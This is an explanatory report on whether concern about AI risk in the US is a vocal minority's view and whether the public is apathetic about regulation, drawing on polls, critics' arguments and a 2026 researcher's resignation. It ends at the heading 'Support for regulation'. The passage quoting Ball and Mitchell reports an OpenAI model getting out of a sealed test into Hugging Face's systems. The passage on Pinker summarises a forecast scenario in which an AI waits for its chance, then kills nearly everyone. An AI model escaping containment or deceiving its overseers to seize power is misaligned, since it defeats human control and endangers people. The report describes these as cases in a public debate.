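# Public concern about AI risk: the claim that it is a vocal minority, and the evidence of apathy toward AI regulation

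## The two claims and how they can be tested

Two claims about public opinion on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) recur in political argument. The first is that the people who worry about AI are a small, loud group. The second is that most of the public does not care whether governments regulate it.

Either side can find support in American figures from the autumn of 2026. In late September, 64% of US adults told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A week after the November 3 midterm elections, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, put AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) drew the opposite lesson from exit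 polls, in which a majority of voters called data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, a top issue. Much of this disagreement arises because people use "care" to mean several different things.

### What the claims assert

The vocal minority claim is that few people are worried about AI, and that those few make enough noise to pass for many. It combines the claim that few people campaign about AI with the claim that most other people are not worried. The first part is true of almost any cause, since hardly anyone campaigns for anything. Political scientists use the term "issue public" for the small part of the population that follows one issue closely and votes or acts on it. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, explains that such groups often move policy more than their numbers would suggest. Its example is gun control in the United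 States, where small, motivated groups have held off measures that most people support in polls. But a vocal few can also voice what the majority already thinks, so testing the claim requires asking people who don't campaign whether they are worried about AI.

The apathy claim concerns interest in rules: most people, on this view, do not care whether government regulates AI.

Either claim could be true without the other. Most people might be unworried about AI but still insist on regulation, just as airline passengers who don't fear a crash may still insist that planes be inspected. In that case, only the vocal minority claim would be right. Or most people might worry that AI will take their jobs, but see that as a matter between themselves and their employers and have no interest in legislation. Then only the apathy claim would be right.

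### Concern, support, salience and action

Here, people count as concerned if they say, when asked, that they are worried about AI or expect harm from it. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of US adults chose "more concerned" and 37% chose "equally", so the share who count as worried depends on whether the 37% are included.

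Support for regulation means saying, when asked, that government should set rules for AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) comes close to it with a question on whether government regulation of AI so far has been too little, too much or about right. (Close, because a person who answers "about the right amount" may be perfectly happy with the rules that exist.)

Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, especially when they vote. Action is what the person does about it, such as voting on it, writing to a representative, giving money or attending a meeting. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, warns that what people think about AI differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. The review drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions, in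 which the vast majority of questions on public opinion were about knowledge and beliefs.

A voter can consistently score high on concern and support but low on salience and action. For example, a hypothetical bookkeeper in Ohio might tell one pollster that AI makes her more concerned than excited, and another that the government has done too little to regulate it. Asked what will decide her vote, she says grocery prices. She votes for the candidate who talks about them without ever looking up that candidate's views on AI, and she has never written to a member of Congress about AI or anything else.

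Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, offers a way to put this in numbers. In the voting models he starts from, each issue carries a weight, *b*, which is its importance to the voter, and a voter's weights add up to 1. The distance between what the voter wants and what the voter gets, |*S* − *Q*|, is the size of the problem. Multiply the two and the result, in the simplest version, is how important a problem the issue is. The "most important problem", which pollsters have asked Americans to name for decades, is the issue with the largest product. With invented numbers for Denise, on a scale of 0 to 10 for the distance:

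| Issue | Weight | Distance | Product | Product if prices settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 0.6 | 8 | 4.8 | 0.6 (distance falls to 1) |
| Health care | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AI | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Denise is further from getting what she wants on AI than on any other issue, but she names the cost of living as the most important problem, so a poll that allows one answer records nothing about her view of AI. If prices settle, she will name AI instead, even though her view of it has not changed. Wlezien found a similar shift in real American polls from 1973 to 2000, in which people named the economy more often when it weakened.

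Replacing the word "problem" with "issue" does not help much. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that the two wordings produced very similar answers and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". Pollsters can instead ask people to rate each issue separately, but Good Authority points out that a respondent can then call every issue very important.

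This explains much of the gap between the midterm figures. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in the NBC News exit poll rated AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, while 3% in a survey by the firm TrueDot.ai picked data centers as the most important issue. Neither kind of answer reliably predicts behavior. *More Important, but for What Exactly?* (Leeper and Robison, 2020) found that the importance people say they attach to an issue plays an insignificant role in how they vote.

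### Apathy, low priority and resignation

People may do nothing about AI because they are apathetic, because it is a low priority for them, or because they are resigned. The inaction looks the same from the outside in each case, but only apathy supports the apathy claim. An apathetic person would not much mind whether a law on AI passed or failed. Denise does mind, but other things come first. A resigned person may mind a great deal but think that nothing they do will make a difference.

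A ranking of priorities cannot show whether people are indifferent to an issue or just consider others more important. In May 2026, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked likely voters in competitive districts which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1% named AI. Housing also got 1% and the conflict with Iran got 2%, but Americans are probably not indifferent to either.

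Some of the evidence hints at resignation. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Dreksler and colleagues found general support for regulation, but low to middling trust in the companies and governments that would have to carry it out. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns in 2026, told the webinar that Mills covered that voters were angry because the world seemed "less and less in their control". But people can be distrustful and angry without being resigned, and those feelings can also bring them to the polls. According to Lundry, 28% of respondents in the TrueDot.ai survey said that the feeling that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote.

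A better test would be to give people an easy and direct say and see whether they use it. Resigned people should use it once they believe it counts, and so should people like Denise, if it takes little effort. Apathetic people should mostly ignore it.

### Worried about what?

Pollsters often ask about "AI" and leave respondents to supply the danger, and the dangers have little in common.

Job loss is among the most familiar worries about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, says in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) that his chief concern is the loss of jobs to AI, including his own. Dreksler and colleagues also list unemployment among the most prominent risks people see, though most people in the North American and European surveys they reviewed did not expect AI to replace them personally in the next few years. Another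 worry is misinformation, such as a faked video of a candidate, which AI makes easy to produce.

Data centers raise local questions about electricity, water and land, so a person can oppose one without having any view on the AI that will run there. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impacts, up from 41% a year earlier. When TrueDot.ai asked what worried people about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills and 15% said harm from AI itself.

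Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. Ortutay and Sanders write that about eight in ten US adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but a person can agree with that without thinking that loss of control is likely. People could also lose control of AI without going extinct. The term "existential risk from AI" covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of human control.

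The vocal minority claim is therefore a different claim for each risk. Theusch would count as worried in a general poll about AI, but his answer would not be evidence that Americans fear extinction. Likewise, evidence that few people fear extinction would not show that few are worried about AI.

### How to read a poll figure

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws home addresses at random. A sample of two thousand people can then represent a whole country, because statisticians can calculate how large the error from chance is likely to be. The method works only if the people selected can take part, so AP-NORC interviews by telephone as well as online, and Pew for years gave tablets and data plans to panel members without home internet.

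The margin of error measures the effect of chance on a poll's result. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95 results in 100 would fall within that margin of the true share. For AP-NORC's 2,140 adults and a share of 50%, the margin is 2.1 points. AP-NORC (2026) publishes a margin of 2.9 because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which adds some error. Smaller groups have larger margins. In the same poll, the margin is 4.3 points for Democrats, 4.7 for Republicans and 6.6 for independents, so a five-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could easily be chance.

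Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026) surveyed 2,150 registered voters in November from opt-in web panels, which consist of people who signed up to take surveys. It weighted the responses by age, education, party and other traits, and stated a margin of error of 2.1 points. That is exactly the margin for a simple random sample of this size, but these respondents were not drawn at random, so the smaller margin does not show that the poll is more precise than AP-NORC's. Weighting can correct for a panel with too few older people, but not for differences that nobody measured, and people who volunteer for online surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than their neighbors. For either kind of sample, the margin of error also excludes the effects of a badly worded question.

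### What each kind of evidence can show

- Statements by critics show who calls the worried a fringe and on what grounds, but not how many people worry.
- Direct polls show how many people express concern or support when someone asks them, including people who had not thought about AI until that moment.
- Experiments show how easily the answers move. TrueDot.ai, in its survey, which OpenAI paid for, asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". The other half first got the chance to say that there had been no influence at all, and the figure fell to 33%, as Lundry reports.
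- Rankings show which issue wins when people must choose, and very little about how they feel about the losers.
- Perception studies compare what people think with what they believe others think, and so can show whether a common view looks rare to those who hold it.
- First-hand accounts show how strangers and legislators treat campaigners, though campaigners do not meet a random sample of either.
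- Votes show what people do when the result counts. A vote for a candidate mixes dozens of motives, and a local ballot measure isolates one question, which in 2026 was usually about a data center.

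## Who calls the worried a fringe, and on what grounds

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that a "relatively small number of radicals" with "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" had major influence on policymakers, and that it had become necessary to oppose them. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that he was responding to messages from the forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt work on the most powerful AI. Some members had written of months of grief and trouble sleeping. By "radicals" LeCun meant people who wanted to slow or stop AI, and he did not say that few people worried about it. In the same comments he said that most people who hear predictions of doom feel powerless, and sometimes angry or depressed.

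François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, compared "AI doomers" to a cult in the same exchange, but he said the same of people who expect AI to bring paradise. He had heard from people so sure that AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement. Others had stopped because they expected to be living in abundance by then. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also used the word "cult", in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He divided those who warn about AI into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from regulation. (The names come from Prohibition, when preachers and smugglers both had reasons to want a ban on alcohol.)

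From 2025 the dismissals also came from the US government. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that he also suggested companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

David Sacks, an investor who was then advising the White House on AI, first disputed the forecasts themselves. In August 2025 he declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) lists his four reasons. He argued that the leading models were close in ability and none was pulling far ahead, and that open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost. He also argued that many specialized products would divide up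 the work, and that models still needed people to prompt them and check their output. None of these reasons concerns how many people believe the forecasts.

In October Sacks accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending the rules to suit a company that is supposed to obey them. In November he argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

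That argument is hard to reconcile with the vocal minority claim, because it implies that Americans do distrust AI. The comparison between China and the United States also doesn't show that donors caused the distrust, since the two countries differ in their press, government and recent economic history as well as in who funds think tanks.

### The Coxon resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He said he had spent three years doing research there and at its rival OpenAI, and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that some of the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning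 about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

More senior people had issued much the same warning to far smaller audiences. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. This time colleagues backed the warning in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working to keep AI systems in line with human intentions, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Within about two days, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary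 as hell".

An audience of that size is weak evidence of how many people agree. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, and it can make agreement look much wider than it is. The cascade argument supports the vocal minority claim better than anything LeCun or Sacks offered.

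Trump and his officials answered within a week. On September 14, Trump told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to use evidence to decide how their time and money can do the most good, and some of its members consider preventing an AI catastrophe a top priority. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

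*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Sacks had left his White House post by then. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to him, notes that Trump had made him co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, whose members include Andreessen. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. On September 24, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies were presenting Amodei as the face of "doomerism".

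Others criticized Coxon himself. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the British science writer Philip Ball found it odd that a "junior researcher" had set off the whole debate. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) instead credits Coxon with a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and says he would probably hire him if he weren't a doomer. But he objects that Coxon passed for a programmer frightened by his own work, when Coxon had moved in effective altruist circles before he joined a lab.

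Goertzel's evidence is a 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken effective altruist money, and a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. His source for the scholarship is another group's reading of the foundation's filings, and he concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point". The publication Pirate Wires also alleged, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients had booked Jacob Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with any outside organization. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the Pirate Wires post to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

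If all of this is true, Coxon was a committed advocate with professional help, and his resignation is weaker evidence that working on AI frightens people who start with an open mind. But Hubinger and Benton were still willing to back him under their own names. And we can't learn from his biography whether the general public is worried about AI.

### Whom the arguments describe

Behind the insults are several separate arguments, and most of them describe somebody other than the public.

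| Argument | Whom it describes | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Few experts agree | AI researchers | A survey of researchers |
| A few donors pay for the campaign | Advocacy groups | Financial records |
| The worried form a subculture | Activists and some laboratory staff | Who they are and how they are connected |
| The fear is industry marketing | AI companies | What the companies gain and what they do |
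| Talk of extinction crowds out present harms | Legislators, journalists and the public | Experiments and studies of coverage |
| Distrust of AI is manufactured | The public | Polls, for how common it is; its cause needs other evidence |

A public opinion poll could refute only a claim about what the public thinks. The other arguments could all be right even if nine in ten people were worried.

### How many experts agree

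In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatures show that worried experts number at least in the hundreds and include senior people. They can't show what share of experts is worried, because people who disagree don't sign. Someone can also want tools for slowing AI down without thinking extinction is likely.

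In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, and the answers are three years old, but a view held by this many respondents is not a fringe view in the field.

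Ball (2026) objects in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that these are the wrong experts. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, but complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at 10%, a figure that seemed "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, he pointed to an incident that summer in which an OpenAI model got out of a sealed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who explains that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On her account, the incident shows poor security at OpenAI rather than a machine beyond human control.

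The complaint about the number is fair, because a probability with no stated method is evidence of how strongly Hubinger feels but little evidence about the world. Mitchell's point is less decisive, since people who fear loss of control also expect engineers to make mistakes, and they worry about what a more capable model would do with the same opportunity. Either way, Ball and Mitchell are arguing about whether the fear is justified.

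In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker criticizes *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI waits until it seems safe, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast, as putting the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and responds in a section headed "Really? Really?". Pinker had already expressed skepticism about such scenarios in a 2018 book.

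Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of exaggerated claims for AI, titled one of his pieces "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030". Taken literally, that title is compatible even with Hubinger's estimate, because survival is still more likely if the odds of extinction are somewhat above 10%. The disagreement is over whether a risk of that size exists and, if it does, what governments should do about it. Someone could agree with Pinker and Marcus on all of this and still believe that millions of people are afraid.

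### Who pays for the campaigns

Much of the money behind the warnings comes from a few people. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher whose work Sacks cited, has mapped hundreds of organizations that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. According to Roytburg, she traces more than $1 billion of funding to a small circle of donors that includes Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was later convicted of fraud. She says the largest donor by far was Moskovitz's organization, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

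But the billion covers efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, which include technical research as well as lobbying. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI itself in 2017. Such a grant would be unlikely to turn the public against AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map were more fragmented than Sacks suggested.

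A sharper version of the charge is that some groups hide their origins. Humans First campaigns for AI safety among Trump's supporters, and more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to have the most powerful models examined before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a part in the group's origins, and that some Trump allies suspect "astroturf", a campaign by wealthy interests presented as a grassroots movement. Readers of the letter have good reason to want to know this, but it doesn't show whether Bannon meant what he signed.

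The AI industry pays for advocacy too. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described Leading the Future, a political committee that defends the growth of AI, as a $100 million effort when it chose its first target. By April 2026 the committee claimed $140 million in contributions and commitments, according to *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*. Its supporters include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz. In the same article, a spokesman for the campaign accused "dark money doomer groups" of spreading misinformation. Each side now accuses the other of roughly what LeCun accused the radicals of.

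Paid advocacy can exist at any level of public concern. Cancer charities have rich donors, salaried staff and advertising agencies, and nobody infers that only a few people care about cancer. Organizations need offices and lobbyists whether or not their cause is popular, and the general public rarely pays for either. An organization's accounts look much the same whether its donors are funding a view that most people already hold, one they have persuaded people of, or one that hardly anyone shares.

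Adelstein suggests looking for the donors' influence in what people fear. He told Roytburg that most of people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about"; people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If a campaign about extinction had created the public's distrust, extinction should feature prominently when people explain that distrust. The test is imperfect, because a campaign could leave people with a general unease that they then attach to more familiar concerns. Still, it makes it harder to attribute a truck driver's worries about his job to Moskovitz and Tallinn.

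### The subculture

Ian Duncan makes this argument at length in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026). He traces the loudest warnings to the rationalists, a movement about 25 years old that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong. Duncan says that nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley concert hall in December 2025 for a ceremony about the possible end of humanity, and that many of them worked for organizations trying to build AI or to contain it.

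Duncan's more serious point is about conflicts of interest. He argues that the people who assess the dangers of AI belong to the same core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances as the people whose work they assess, so governments should require declarations of interest and have outsiders repeat the assessments. Those measures would be sensible even if every warning were correct. But a ceremony in Berkeley is very weak evidence about public opinion, since a movement with a small and peculiar core can still have majority support.

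In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026) applies the cult comparison to the AI industry itself, whose investors are betting on a machine that will surpass all human intellect and solve all of humanity's problems. She argues that such beliefs are no longer fringe and that mainstream discussion treats many of the conclusions drawn from them as settled fact. If she is right, an idea that starts in a subculture can still become common.

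### Marketing and distraction

The suspicion that companies spread the fear themselves predates the Trump administration's version. In the autumn of 2023, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng said that large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with free, open-source models. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, made a milder claim in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* that the doomers might be helping big companies without meaning to, because only those companies could afford to comply with heavy regulation.

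Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, raises the same suspicion from the left. In the week after Coxon's resignation, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown. According to Huxiu, Musk had also called the Coxon episode a "psy-op". Lennard asks whether the calls for a slowdown were more hype to attract investment. Ball also suspects that alarm can help sell AI, since a technology that could end civilization must be very powerful.

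Companies can profit from warnings, either through rules that burden smaller rivals or by seeming more important. But the September warnings were poor marketing by the usual measures. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell amid them, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. Goertzel says Coxon left two months before his equity vested, and even Goertzel thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers can support the same law, so evidence that some people profit does not show that everyone else is pretending.

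Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid addressing the harm AI already does. Ball lists fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violations and faked videos that undermine elections, and he cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's warning that existential threats may act as a smokescreen for such dangers. Researchers have tested by experiment whether warnings about extinction draw people's attention away from present harms.

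The distraction argument depends on there already being considerable concern to divert. Lennard finds the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious because they came as a "cross-political consensus" was growing against data centers and AI in classrooms. Ball mentions "widespread growing unease" about the speed of AI's advance and calls for urgent legislation against the dangers on his list. He would presumably tell a pollster that AI worries him and that governments should regulate it.

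## What people say when asked about AI directly

If Ball did tell a pollster that, he would be giving the usual answer, at least among Americans. In the AP-NORC poll of US adults conducted September 24 to 28, 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow, Ortutay and Sanders report. According to Labow, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said too fast. The Republican majority is small enough to be chance, but the interviews began only ten days after Trump called the whole thing a hoax.

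Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national telephone poll of adults conducted September 24 to 27, offered four views of what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 30% said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the week before, likewise describes the public as wanting to slow AI but not stop it.

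Other pollsters got lower figures that month. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 55% said slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Part of the difference comes from how easily respondents could avoid choosing. About a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample was unsure or gave no answer, while hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll failed to pick one of the three options. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, supporters of a slowdown outnumbered opponents by about four to one.

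### Feelings and forecasts

Wanting AI to slow down differs slightly from being worried about it. Pollsters measure worry mainly by asking people how they feel about AI and what they expect it to do.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys and found that more people were negative about AI than positive in all of them. He left out opt-in panels because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked its probability panel the same question, 3% agreed.

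Negative answers are not always in the majority, though. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20 how AI would affect the country over the next decade, 42% expected a negative effect. In May, nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University that AI did more harm than good, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) polled 1,128 adult citizens in August of that year and found that 36% thought AI's drawbacks for society outweighed its benefits.

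| Survey | Date | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Neither, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept. 2026 | Harm or good in their daily lives | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| Pew, in Roser | June 2026 | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb.–March 2026 | Effect on the US over ten years | 42% | 17% | 41% |
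| Reuters/Ipsos, in Lange | Sept. 2026 | Present effect on society | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| YouGov | Aug. 2025 | Benefits or drawbacks for society | 36% | 25% | 39% |

Most Americans do not call AI harmful on balance, as the lower rows show, and someone could cite this in defense of the vocal minority claim. But the people who don't call it harmful are mostly not enthusiasts. They see good and bad in about equal measure, or they don't know. In the Pew survey, 37% were as concerned as they were excited, and it would be odd to call them unworried. Those who feel good about AI are the small group in these polls. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, which Roser includes, 17% of adults called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

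People are also more pessimistic about AI's effects on the country than on themselves. In an Economist/YouGov poll from around the start of June 2026, 41% of Americans expected AI's effects on the economy to be mostly or entirely negative, and 17% expected them to be mostly or entirely positive. When asked about their own lives, 37% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. YouGov (2026) notes that Americans tend to be more positive about their own prospects on many other topics. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans likewise expected AI to destroy jobs, but workers did not expect to lose their own.

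The largest shares of people express concern about AI when a question names a specific danger. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in early October 2026, 84% called AI a threat to American workers, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Fewer said the same of competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). The voters judged each threat separately, so the figures do not show that they would put AI ahead of immigration when choosing a candidate.

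### Whether concern is growing

The news media covered the warnings of September 2026 heavily while many of these pollsters were conducting their surveys. Lange reports that 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If people were just repeating what they had heard that month, as an availability cascade suggests, concern should have jumped after Coxon resigned.

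Concern about AI hardly moved. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53% in September. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March, but the increase is no bigger than the poll's margin of error.

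The longest record comes from Pew, in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. The concerned share has stayed within two points since. Roser points out that the comparison with 2021 is less exact because Pew's question that year used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. A cascade could still have happened in 2023, but Coxon's posts can't have created this level of concern, because it already existed three years before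 he wrote them.

Other questions do show a recent rise. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the 55% Quinnipiac found in March was 11 points higher than in April 2025. The share telling Gallup and Bentley that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026. Gallup (2026) calls this a reversal because attitudes had been improving for two years.

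Pew's main question has missed the change, perhaps partly because it records only whether concern or excitement is stronger. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is badly frightened now gives the same answer both times. Answers to Pew's more specific questions have changed. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), based on a survey of 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18, reports more worry that AI is moving too fast. The share expecting AI to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years also rose sharply, and young adults drove the change.

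### Who is less worried

Republicans are less worried than Democrats, but the gap is modest by the standards of American politics. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and only about one in ten in either party were more excited than concerned. The difference may be fairly new, since Pew titled its report on the survey "Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs". A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits, and the researchers concluded that AI was not a polarized issue.

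Adults under 30 were more negative about AI than adults as a whole in a May 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley. Of those under 30, 47% said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) finds the same pattern in a February survey. Older adults in that survey were more often unsure, so some of their apparent calm is indecision.

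In a December 2025 Fox News poll, majorities of voters in every group preferred developing AI carefully to racing countries like China. Men, Republicans and voters 65 and older were more likely than other voters to want to press ahead, and fathers were more likely than mothers to want this.

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that the people who used AI most often, including daily users, had highly positive opinions of it, but they were a relatively small group. Among all adults in the survey, 49% thought AI was having a negative effect on the world and 18% a positive one. Heavy users may be more positive because people who already like AI use it more. The trend so far doesn't suggest that the rest of the public will worry less as they gain experience with AI. Quinnipiac found that more Americans were using AI in March 2026 than a year earlier, and that more of them expected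 it to do harm. An AI researcher or investor whose friends are all heavy users could get the impression that hardly anyone is worried.

### Support for regulation

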